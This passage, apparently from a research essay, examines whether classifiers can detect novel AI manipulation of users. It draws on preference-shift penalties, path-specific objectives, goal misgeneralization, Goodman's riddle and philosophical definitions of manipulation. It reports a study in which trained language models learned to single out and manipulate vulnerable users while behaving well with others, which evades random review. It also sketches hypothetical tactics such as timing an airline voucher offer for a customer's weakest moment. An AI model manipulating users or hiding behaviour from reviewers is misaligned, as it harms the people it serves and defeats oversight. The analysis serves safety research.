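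- Declaring one set of preferences correct requires a moral judgment that is hard to make in complicated settings, and pursuing those preferences can still change them.
- Their own proposal accepts a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction, and then looks for the best of the accepted policies. Bob's two versions disagree completely, so the system may do nothing for him.

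They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. For example, a patient may hate physiotherapy at first and want it every day once it starts to work. The numbers are the same for the patient and Bob, so a system that learned only how people's evaluations change could not tell the cases apart. Asking users afterwards whether an assistant manipulated them has a related problem, because they answer using the views that the assistant changed.

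### What repeated contact does to people

Repeated contact with an AI system can shift people's judgments even if the system never argues for anything. In Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people each saw 100 groups of faces, each for half a second, and decided whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers labelled 65% of the groups "more sad". Because the answers were noisy, leaning towards the more common one was an easy way to predict them.

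Another 50 people judged 300 groups. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. The share of "more sad" first answers, given before they saw the network's, rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 rounds to 61.4% in the last. That is about 0.04 percentage points per round, far too little to notice in any single round. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such rise. When the researchers described the network as another person, the share reached only 55.3%, so the effect depended partly on believing that the answers came from an AI.

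In a second task, people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right, and an algorithm overstated it by about 25 points. Over five blocks, people's own estimates came to exceed the true percentage by 5 points on average, and the bias grew by about a point per block. In the main version of this task, people reported that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. If the same is true of assistants, user surveys would understate harmful drift. But Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the bias lasts, and a quick judgment about faces is probably easier to shift than a political conviction.

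People might protect themselves by learning which assistants to distrust, but they may need feedback to do so. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions in turn with an assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable one. Someone whose opinion of a power station is moving by 0.2 points a day gets no such feedback. The experiments show that misplaced trust can persist, but not whether shifts in one belief accumulate, because the five questions were separate.

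Studies that last for weeks have mostly measured people's relationships with the chatbot or with other people. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition found the chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions, felt closer to it, and told it more about themselves. The study does not claim that closeness caused them to disclose more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment that randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks. The effect in the title is a change in how people experience each other, which a classifier for manipulative messages is not designed to detect.

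The evidence on dependence is less settled. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic replies raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.08 on its rating scale and their willingness to use the AI again by 0.51. Small shifts have more chances to accumulate when a user returns more often. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study that linked longer use of ChatGPT to more loneliness and emotional dependence, but the effects were small and the study had no control group. The paper also describes a 2021 experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which people had seven short chats with a chatbot over three weeks and liked it less as time went on. Attachment therefore does not always grow with use, although chatbots have improved a great deal since then.

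*Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer to the design needed for the power-station example. Each participant discussed one fixed topic, such as climate change, with the same language model over four weeks. The dataset contains more than 30,000 conversational turns and a measure of persuasion for every session. Researchers could use it to estimate whether shifts on one topic add up, though four weeks is much shorter than 200 days.

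### Drift and steering

A change in someone's beliefs over repeated use is drift. It is steering if the system chooses its replies to produce that change. The network in the faces experiment had no goal concerning people and was wrong in a consistent direction. The always-wrong assistants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were steering, because the researchers had told them which answer to argue for. The news assistant could be doing either, since its slant might come from its training text or from a reward that rises when users support the plant. The conversations could be identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart may require an experiment on the system, such as changing the reward, retraining, and checking whether the slant disappears.

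Training can produce steering that nobody requested. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, models learned to identify and manipulate vulnerable users, even when only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable, and treated the others properly. A reviewer sampling conversations at random would therefore see mostly good behaviour. None of the studies of repeated use described above shows a deployed system steering a belief over months, so the evidence for accumulated influence is mainly evidence of drift.

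The difference affects how a learned concept should classify the 40-point shift. Drift from slanted training text moves the user's opinion just as far, but it seems to fall outside the definitions of manipulation used by Akbulut and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, because it is neither deliberate nor aimed at a hidden objective.

### Penalising the shift or removing the incentive

One proposed remedy is to predict drift before deployment and penalise it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed this for systems that choose items for a feed. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers uₜ and an item as a list x, and measure engagement as the dot product uₜ·x. They train a model on records of past choices to predict how preferences develop, then use it to simulate users' responses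 to a new recommender.

They compare the predicted preferences with two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences u₀. The other, vₜ, is what the preferences would have become if the recommender had shown items at random, which they use as an approximation to having no recommender. At each step the new system earns

uₜ·x + ν₁(u₀·x) + ν₂(vₜ·x)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of each baseline. An item scores well only if the user would also have valued it under the initial preferences and the undisturbed ones.

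In simulation, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences and −1.09 when judged by the preferences they would have had without its influence. Adding the penalty terms at equal weight reduced engagement by about 30%, to 5.28, and raised the other two scores to 6.21 and 4.57. This brought users' choices much closer to what they would otherwise have valued. However, the users were artificial, and the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation.

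Choosing a baseline is harder for a chat assistant. A random feed is a plausible substitute for having no recommender, but an assistant that gives random answers is nothing like having no assistant. Either baseline would also penalise an assistant for teaching someone a relevant fact that changed their mind. The penalty's accuracy also depends on the model that predicts the shift, which has to forecast how people respond to recommendations unlike those in its records. Even in the simulation, the learned model estimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score at 8.91 when the true value was 6.33, although it still ranked the policies correctly. Developers can penalise a novel technique without a classifier that recognises it, but only if their model of people predicts the technique's effect.

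Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the system's incentive to cause a shift. They call a part of the world delicate, such as a person's political beliefs, if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. Let z be the delicate part, z(a) its course if the system takes action a, and z(ā) its course under some default action ā. Ordinary training maximises U(a, z(a)), where U is the total reward. A path-specific objective maximises U(a, z(ā)) instead, so the system gets no reward for changes it causes in z.

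They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person would stay put, so it sees no gain from pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, developers could compute the news assistant's reward as if the user's support for the plant had changed as it would have with a default assistant, so raising support would earn nothing.

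A path-specific objective makes the system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a case where it isn't, because users grow more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable because people already encounter pressure from many directions. The faces experiment gives reason to doubt this, at least for quick judgments, because a network with no incentive to influence anyone still made people noticeably more biased. An assistant trained on a path-specific objective could therefore pass on a slant from its training text and move the user by 40 points.

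Developers would also need a causal model of how the assistant affects the user's beliefs, and some way to observe those beliefs. When the interaction lasts more than one step, experiments alone generally can't measure the effect that the objective requires, so developers would have to rely on simulation or further assumptions. They would have to decide which beliefs count as delicate. If every belief counts, a tutor whose reward depends on what its pupils come to believe would have no incentive to teach.

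## Why labelled examples leave new cases undecided

A classifier trained on familiar manipulation will give some score to the airline's question sequence, or to a history of 200 slightly slanted answers, but its labelled examples only partly determine that score. Many rules fit every example but score new cases differently, and which rule the classifier learns depends on how its training method favours some rules over others.

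### A billion rules that fit

Suppose annotators describe messages by five yes-or-no features: a false statement, emotional pressure, a hidden aim, harm to the target, and a choice that the target would later reject. Familiar manipulation, such as a fake investment offer with a countdown clock, has all five, while ordinary honest advice has none. Suppose the training set contains thousands of examples of each and nothing else.

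Five features allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A rule labels every combination either manipulative or acceptable, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. The training set fixes the labels of two combinations and leaves the other 30 open, so 2³⁰ rules, about 1.07 billion, fit it without an error. For any one of the 30 open combinations, exactly half of these rules give "manipulative" and half give "acceptable". More examples of the same two combinations don't eliminate any of these rules.

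Now suppose the airline's assistant finds that customers accept almost anything in the first minute after a long wait, so it times its offer for that minute. It calmly explains that the airline would prefer to give a $150 voucher but that the customer can have a $420 refund. The customer takes the voucher, which leaves them $270 worse off, and regrets it the next day.

| Feature | Familiar manipulation | Honest advice | The well-timed offer |
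|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Yes | No | No |
| Emotional pressure | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden aim | Yes | No | No |
| Harm to the target | Yes | No | Yes |
| A choice the target would later reject | Yes | No | Yes |

A learner could reduce the number of candidate rules by considering only those that use a single feature, such as "a message is manipulative if it contains a false statement". Five such rules fit the training set. The rules based on falsehood, pressure and hidden aims classify the well-timed offer as non-manipulative, while those based on harm and later rejection classify it as manipulative.

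Different restrictions on the rules lead to different majorities. If the learner is limited to rules of the form "every feature in this group must be present", 31 rules fit the training set, one for each possible group, and only 3 of them flag the offer. If it is limited to rules of the form "at least one feature in this group must be present", 31 rules also fit, but 24 of them flag the offer. The examples are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the restriction.

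Annotators can also disagree about whether a feature is present. The assistant discloses that the airline prefers the voucher, but not why it waited. An annotator who counted the undisclosed reason for waiting as a hidden aim would change the table, and the rule based on hidden aims would then flag the offer.

### Why a good test score does not settle it

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the general problem. A training procedure searches a set of possible rules F for a rule f with a low average error

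R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X is an input, Y is its correct label, ℓ measures the error on one case, and the average runs over the training distribution. Developers then check f on held-out examples, which they set aside before training but which come from the same distribution. The procedure is underspecified if it could return many rules that do about equally well on this check. An input that never occurs in the training distribution adds nothing to R(f), so a rule can treat that input in any way at all without affecting its score.

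D'Amour and colleagues trained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. In every application they studied, the resulting systems scored about the same on held-out examples but differed on stress tests, which probe behavior that ordinary held-out examples don't cover. The systems date from 2020 and none was built to detect manipulation, but the reasoning about R(f) applies to any classifier. Two manipulation classifiers with the same training data and the same test score may therefore treat the well-timed offer differently, and developers can't tell from the score which one they have.

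More varied examples help up to a point. Each labelled example of a new combination halves the number of rules that fit, and labels for all 32 combinations would leave only one. But the list of features omits timing. Adding it gives 64 combinations and 2⁶⁴ possible rules. If none of the 32 labelled combinations exploits timing, 2³² rules still fit, as many as with five features and no labels. Every message that exploits timing remains undecided. In Ord's terms, classifying such a message requires hyperpolation, because the examples never varied in whether they exploited timing.

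This count allows every conceivable rule, and someone who knows more about how the features combine can infer much more from labelled examples. Suppose the degree of manipulation is the sum of a constant, a contribution from each of the five features, and a contribution from each of the ten pairs, which makes 16 unknown numbers. Annotators could determine them by scoring the 16 combinations in which at most two features are present, and the scores of the other 16 combinations would follow. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) proves a general theorem of this kind for models of how attributes shape data. If attributes interact only in certain listed ways and training covers every combination on the list, then, under some further assumptions, models that are equivalent on those combinations are equivalent on all possible combinations.

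The theorem requires a list of interactions as an input, and nobody has one for manipulation. Some features seem to interact. Organising a surprise party involves a lie and a hidden aim, and most people would not call it manipulation, but the same lie told to commit fraud is a clear case. A timing effect might also interact with tiredness, trust or loneliness in ways no one has examined.

### When features come apart

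The five-feature training set works well as long as the features occur together. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) call it model splintering when such features stop occurring together. Their main example is death. They say that before the 20th century, people defined it as the stopping of the heart. This definition was useful because a stopped heart was easy to observe and the other signs of death accompanied it, with the person never responding again and the brain beginning to decay. Surgeons then learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking the next day, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths.

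People responded by adopting a definition based on the brain. Franklin and colleagues call this kind of response concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to a new setting in a way that "preserves as much of its meaning as possible". They expect the definition to change again if doctors ever learn to rebuild brains. They think all human concepts outside mathematics are collections of correlated features, so any of them can splinter.

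The phrase describes a goal but not how to reach it. The old examples of death could not show whether the heart or the brain mattered more, since the two had always failed together. People chose the brain because of what else they knew and cared about, such as whether the patient would ever wake up. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the primer, adds in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, that some concepts have only one real successor and others have several. Temperature has at least two, the quantity that physicists define and the feeling of hot or cold. Manipulation could similarly divide into influence that bypasses a person's reasoning and influence that serves a concealed objective. The definitions of Akbulut and colleagues and of Smith and colleagues already differ along these lines.

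Machine learning systems can fail after much smaller changes. Franklin and colleagues imagine a classifier trained to tell wolves from foxes, using photographs in which every wolf stands on snow and every fox on grass. The easiest difference to learn is the background colour, and a classifier that learns it will fail when the animals appear in other habitats. They also mention a real system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on medical images. It was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, so it mostly recognised patients doctors had already diagnosed.

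Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found the same failure in a system that acts. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

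The agent still picked up many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that simply moved or jumped to the right. A developer who saw only the 59.13% figure might conclude that the agent was seeking the coin and often failing. Similarly, a manipulation classifier that has learned only to recognise pressure will catch some new techniques, because some of them also involve pressure.

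The agent had learned more than one wrong rule. One part of it chose the moves, and another estimated how much reward lay ahead. The estimates were highest at the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the moves had followed the estimates, the agent would have stopped there, but it ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The same training had produced "go right" in one part and "be at the wall" in the other, and neither was the intended goal.

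### Goodman's riddle

Nelson Goodman raised a version of this problem in the 1950s, when he asked why observing green emeralds supports the claim that all emeralds are green. He invented the colour word "grue". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Until t, every green emerald that anyone examines is also grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims make different predictions about emeralds first examined after t.

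A similar rival to the concept of manipulation agrees with the ordinary concept on every technique in the labelled data and counts every other technique as acceptable. Each labelled example supports both concepts equally. A judge that only looks for a fixed list of cues behaves very much like this rival, contrived as it sounds, because it accepts anything that lacks those cues.

Whether a rule looks simple depends on the language one starts from. Most people first object that "grue" is an artificial word whose definition mentions a date. Goodman answers with a second invented word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date.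 The words of each language can be defined in the other in this way, so nothing in the grammar or logic of the definitions shows which pair is natural.

Goodman's own solution relies on how often words have been used in past predictions. People have used "green" in many and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better entrenched, and a claim with better entrenched words overrides a rival that fits the evidence equally well. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this solution is inadequate. Even if it works for emeralds, it helps little with the five features, because "lie", "pressure", "hidden aim", "harm" and "regret" are all old, common ideas, and none is clearly better entrenched than the rest. When two conflicting claims both fit the evidence and neither overrides the other, Goodman calls them nonprojectible, and his rules don't decide new cases.

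### Whether simplicity picks the intended rule

Among the rules that fit their examples, most learners favour simple ones. No ordinary classifier would learn "grue", because nothing in a picture of an emerald shows whether t has passed. One can reasonably hope that a preference for simple rules would also lead a classifier from familiar examples to the real concept of manipulation.

Suppose an idealised learner gives each rule a starting probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the rule's shortest description in terms of the learner's own features. If the description of "flag an aggressive tone" is 10 bits shorter than that of the intended rule, the odds start at 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1 in favour of "flag an aggressive tone". Examples that both rules label the same way leave these odds unchanged, however many the learner sees.

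An example on which the two rules disagree shifts the odds between them a lot. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of messages at random. A calm, manipulative message then has a 0.9 probability of being labelled "manipulative" under the intended rule and 0.1 under the tone rule, so each such label multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by 9. Four of them multiply the odds by 9⁴ = 6,561, which more than cancels the tone rule's head start. If annotators consistently mislabelled calm manipulation as acceptable, the same messages would strengthen the tone rule instead.

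Real networks only loosely resemble this learner, but the coin experiments show a similar pattern. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Once "go right" sometimes failed, seeking the coin became the better rule. This is the best evidence for the hopeful view, since a little variety in the right feature, the coin's position, was enough for the agent to seek coins far outside the positions it had trained on.

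But the amount of variety needed differs between tasks. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they instead scattered the cheese over a larger region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. A person might well have guessed that shape mattered rather than colour, and the training levels fit both guesses.

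For a manipulation classifier, the simplest separating feature may well be tone or wording. Angry words, flattery and countdown phrases appear directly in the text it receives. Harm and regret mostly happen after the conversation ends, so the classifier has to infer them from knowledge about money, health or the particular customer. Senders try to keep hidden aims out of the text. Langosco and colleagues expect learned substitutes to rely on features that are simpler or that the learner's built-in biases favour, and wording fits that description.

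How researchers collect examples can strengthen or weaken this shortcut. Wang and colleagues searched film scripts for key phrases, which probably brought in some innocent dialogues that contain those phrases. These dialogues would teach a classifier that a phrase alone isn't enough to show manipulation, but they would do little to stop it from treating the absence of such phrases as a sign of innocence.

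Sometimes the unintended rule fits the training data better than the intended one, and then even unlimited data of the same kind would favour it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have used information not in the picture, so a classifier that ignored the marks would have scored lower. Similarly, if a company sold only vouchers and its staff used manipulative tactics mainly when selling them, the word "voucher" would help predict the label in that company's conversations but would be useless at another company.

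Current language models start from a much better position than the coin agent. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all, so the agent could hardly have formed the goal of reaching it. A language model's training text includes kind lies, surprise parties, honest salespeople who ruined their customers, and many other cases where falsehood, pressure or harm occurs without the others. The model therefore very probably represents the three separately, and the count of a billion rules greatly exaggerates the uncertainty of a classifier built on it.

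Armstrong makes a similar argument for optimism in the AXRP interview. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy and sad people. The rule that best fits its training may concern only the videos. But if the AI has a good model of the world, a rule about real people's happiness should also be fairly easy to find, and much easier than a rule about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he believes this strongly but hasn't proved it. Even if he is right, the intended rule is only one of a few sensible candidates, and selecting it requires something other than the examples.

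That is roughly the situation with the well-timed offer. Even if a model represented all five features perfectly, the labelled examples would still fit five sensible single-feature rules and many combinations of them. Developers can find out which rule a classifier follows by testing it on messages that the candidate rules classify differently, and some algorithms keep several candidate rules for this purpose. Someone still has to decide whether the well-timed offer is manipulation.

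## Whether a new technique has a correct classification

There may already be a correct answer to whether the well-timed offer is manipulation, just as a patient has a disease before a doctor diagnoses it. Or there may be no correct answer until people decide on one, as when a council votes on whether to allow drones in its parks. This matters for judging a detector, because letting a new technique through is an error only if "manipulative" was the correct label.

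### Finding an answer or making one

The word "manipulation" may work like the word "gold", which people used long before they knew any chemistry. Iron pyrite fooled many of them, but it wasn't gold even then, because the word applied to whatever had the same inner makeup as the usual samples, although nobody could yet describe that makeup. Similarly, the word "gaslighting" comes from a 1938 play, but a husband who made his wife doubt her own memory a century earlier was already manipulating her, even if nobody had a name for what he was doing.

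In the AXRP interview, Armstrong discusses when there is only one way to extend a concept to new cases. This is easiest when the everyday concept approximates a precise one. A car painted a new colour is obviously still a car. Physicists had to revise their concept of energy for relativity, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. Armstrong warns that physics may be a misleading example, because its laws turned out to be surprisingly simple and people may have discarded alternatives. If familiar manipulation has a simple common core, any technique with that core is manipulation, whether or not anyone has noticed, but the comparison with gold fails if there is no such core.

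The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most everyday concepts have gaps that nobody can close in advance, which he called open texture. He imagined an animal that looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The rules for using the word "cat" don't settle whether this animal is a cat, because nobody had such an animal in mind when learning them. Someone can remove the vagueness of "tall" by choosing a minimum height, but can't remove open texture this way, because no set of rules can anticipate every surprise.

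H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, applied the idea to a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's toy car. Hart thought a judge has to choose in such cases, and can do so sensibly by weighing the peace of the park against the children's pleasure. His critic Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working army truck that residents want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but the rule hardly seems aimed at it, so a rule's purpose may matter even when its wording looks clear. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept Alignment* that legal systems regularly redraw the practical boundaries of a society's values case by case in this way.

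Some philosophers think manipulation has no common core. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes two such views. Felicia Ackerman connects the word with features such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen thinks influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a person like a machine. His features include exploiting psychological weaknesses, being non-transparent and having effects the person doesn't want. The well-timed offer exploits a weakness and has effects that customers regret, but it is fairly open, so it falls in the middle, where Cohen expects no clear boundary. On this view, a classifier that accepts a fake investment offer is wrong, but one that accepts the well-timed offer may not be, at least until someone decides how to classify such offers.

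Armstrong's remarks on legal equality suggest a further possibility, that several rulings would be equally good. People have many feelings about fairness, and the same story can provoke opposite reactions depending on how someone tells it. In developing legal equality, people turned some of those feelings into a workable principle and left others aside. Armstrong thinks that if they started again from the same feelings, they might arrive at something quite different. There is also no neutral way to pick the best result, because what counts as extending a concept well is itself a value judgment.

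Even if the concept of manipulation has several good extensions, others can be bad. Armstrong thinks "all men are created equal" leads fairly directly to votes for women, even though the people who wrote the phrase didn't intend that. By contrast, a rule that accepts every technique not yet on a list of manipulative ones is a bad extension, because it would defeat the point of having the concept.

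When several extensions are reasonable, Armstrong suggests combining them conservatively, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose replies are scored for acceptability from 0 to 1 under three standards. One reply gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another gets 0.6 under each standard. The first has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.6. But its logarithms add to about −2.5, compared with −1.5 for the second, so the combined score favours the second reply, which has no very low score. Armstrong calls this a placeholder for a full method, and it fails when exactly what counts as good under one standard counts as bad under another.

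### What philosophers think manipulation is

Philosophers who look for a common core to manipulation have proposed several. One is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this covers influence that works without any deliberation, as people commonly imagine subliminal advertising to work. The literal reading misses much everyday manipulation, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip still deliberates. A looser reading counts any non-rational influence on a decision, but this is too broad. It would include dressing up for a job interview, because one day's clothes are weak evidence of what a candidate is usually like.

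Robert Noggle instead treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In his 1996 account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something less relevant. This explains Iago's manipulation of Othello very well. It doesn't fit nagging and peer pressure as well, since everyone involved may know what is happening. Noggle's 2025 version therefore adds akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, so that trickery and pressure both work by causing a mistake.

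Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account of manipulation as the most influential, but argues that it "fails where it matters most". His *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives a reason specific to AI. The trickery account suits people who use AI to commit fraud, because they intend to mislead. It is harder to apply when an AI system manipulates people without anyone intending it, because such systems are generally thought to have no intentions of their own.

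Other philosophers emphasise pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that taking it is best, but agrees because refusing would be awkward. Most defenders of this view claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, so an influence without pressure could still be manipulative.

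In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. Elsewhere they describe manipulation more broadly as hidden influence that people are unaware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". The broader definition fits framing effects and gaslighting but, like the trickery account, has trouble accounting for nagging, which is done openly.

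Klenk's own account, in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2021), locates the fault in carelessness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a manipulator chooses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons for the other person to act, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. A salesman who uses whichever sells more, a good argument or a flattering lie, is manipulating customers even when he uses the good argument, and he need not intend to mislead anyone.

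### A test based on informed endorsement

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes a standard specifically for AI. It is based on what people would think under semi-ideal conditions, where they have seen all the publicly available relevant information and had enough time to deliberate. Under his standard, an AI's statement is deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those they would endorse under these conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to their choices.

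To endorse a belief or choice is to judge it appropriate for oneself in one's actual situation. For example, an informed customer might accept a flight change at once while recognising that their less informed self ought to read the conditions first. Tarsney wants a standard that researchers can test on real people without having to decide what is rational or good, so he doesn't assume that people deliberate well or draw the right conclusions from the information. Otherwise, developers could justify hiding evidence about a vaccine's side effects by arguing that this makes people's beliefs about its safety more accurate.

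The test looks simplest for a question with two answers, such as whether the nuclear power station will lower electricity bills. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that it will and would settle on 60% under semi-ideal conditions. An assistant that raises the user's estimate to 50% is not deceptive, but one that lowers it to 20% is. An assistant that raises it to 88% is a borderline case. Measured in percentage points, the gap shrinks from 30 to 28, so the assistant passes. Tarsney also suggests Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If q is the endorsed probability and p the user's actual one, it is

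D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With natural logarithms, D rises from 0.19 to 0.25, so the assistant fails. Such cases have no answer until someone chooses the measure.

The test is useful for the airline's question sequence because it works even if nobody knows why the sequence succeeds. Suppose customers would take the refund if the assistant didn't ask its questions. The questions are manipulative if customers would consider the voucher the worse choice once they knew the fare rules and had time to think; otherwise, the questions pass the test.

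A definition of manipulation that ignores the method of influence would also exclude an app that secretly conditioned smokers to quit, provided they would endorse quitting, although many people would call the conditioning manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation can seem wrong even when it benefits the person. Tarsney replies to accounts that consider the method that a trustworthy adviser also influences people without much deliberation on their part, and that what matters is whether they would endorse the result.

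Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, makes the opposite complaint, that definitions based only on effects cover too much because they include simple and less dangerous forms of deception. Under such a definition, an assistant that misremembers a baggage rule would count as deceptive. Berger would require the system to have a state that works like a belief that the claim is false, and another that works like a desire for the person to believe it. His definition concerns deception, but a similar requirement for manipulation would exclude influence that a system isn't aiming at. Tarsney, however, thinks that an AI able to talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head".

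### Three new cases and an old one

The accounts can be compared on three cases adapted from the experiments and examples in earlier sections:

- **Selected facts.** An assistant openly argues for the power station, with dozens of true claims that arrive faster than the user can check them. Its developers trained it to pick whichever facts shift opinion most.
- **Timed rewards.** An app pays out equally on two options but times the payments so that users come to prefer the one its owner favours.
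- **Slow shift.** Over 200 ordinary exchanges, a news assistant raises a user's support for the station from 30 to 70. The slant comes from its training text, and nobody intended it or checked for it.

The table also includes a familiar tactic, in which a sales assistant invents a deadline to hurry a customer into a bad purchase. The verdicts come from applying each definition to the cases, not from the philosophers themselves.

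| Account | Invented deadline | Selected facts | Timed rewards | Slow shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (looser reading) | Yes | Only if speed and volume prevent reflection | Yes | Probably not |
| Trickery | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to make users surer than all the facts warrant | Yes, if the aim is to make one option seem to pay better | No |
| Pressure | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
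| Hidden influence | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes on the broad version, no on the narrow one |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Informed endorsement | Yes | Depends on what full information would lead the user to believe | No, if the options are equally good | Depends on what full information would lead the user to believe |

Timed rewards look the least like ordinary manipulation, but most of the accounts can classify them as manipulation fairly easily. Conditioning is a standard example of influence that bypasses reason, users can't easily notice the timing, and the app's owner doesn't care whether users have any reason to prefer the favoured option. So a case isn't hard just because it is unfamiliar. For this technique, it seems fairly plausible that the concept already contains the answer.

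Tarsney's test gives the odd verdict here. Someone steered towards one of two equally good options is no worse off by their own informed judgment, so the choice passes the test. If the app also leaves users thinking that one option pays better, it is deceptive on that point. Even then, the test has to be extended, because Tarsney wrote it for language and the app may not use any.

Selected facts are harder to classify because they resemble honest argument. The user knows that the assistant is taking a side and can ask for the other one, so the influence isn't hidden in the usual sense. The assistant also gives real reasons. On Klenk's account, the influence is still manipulative because the assistant's developers selected the facts for their effect. On Tarsney's, a one-sided case is harmless if it moves the user towards the view that the full evidence would support, and deceptive if it moves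 them away. He gives the example of a news channel that suggests a group is unusually criminal by endlessly reporting real crimes by its members.

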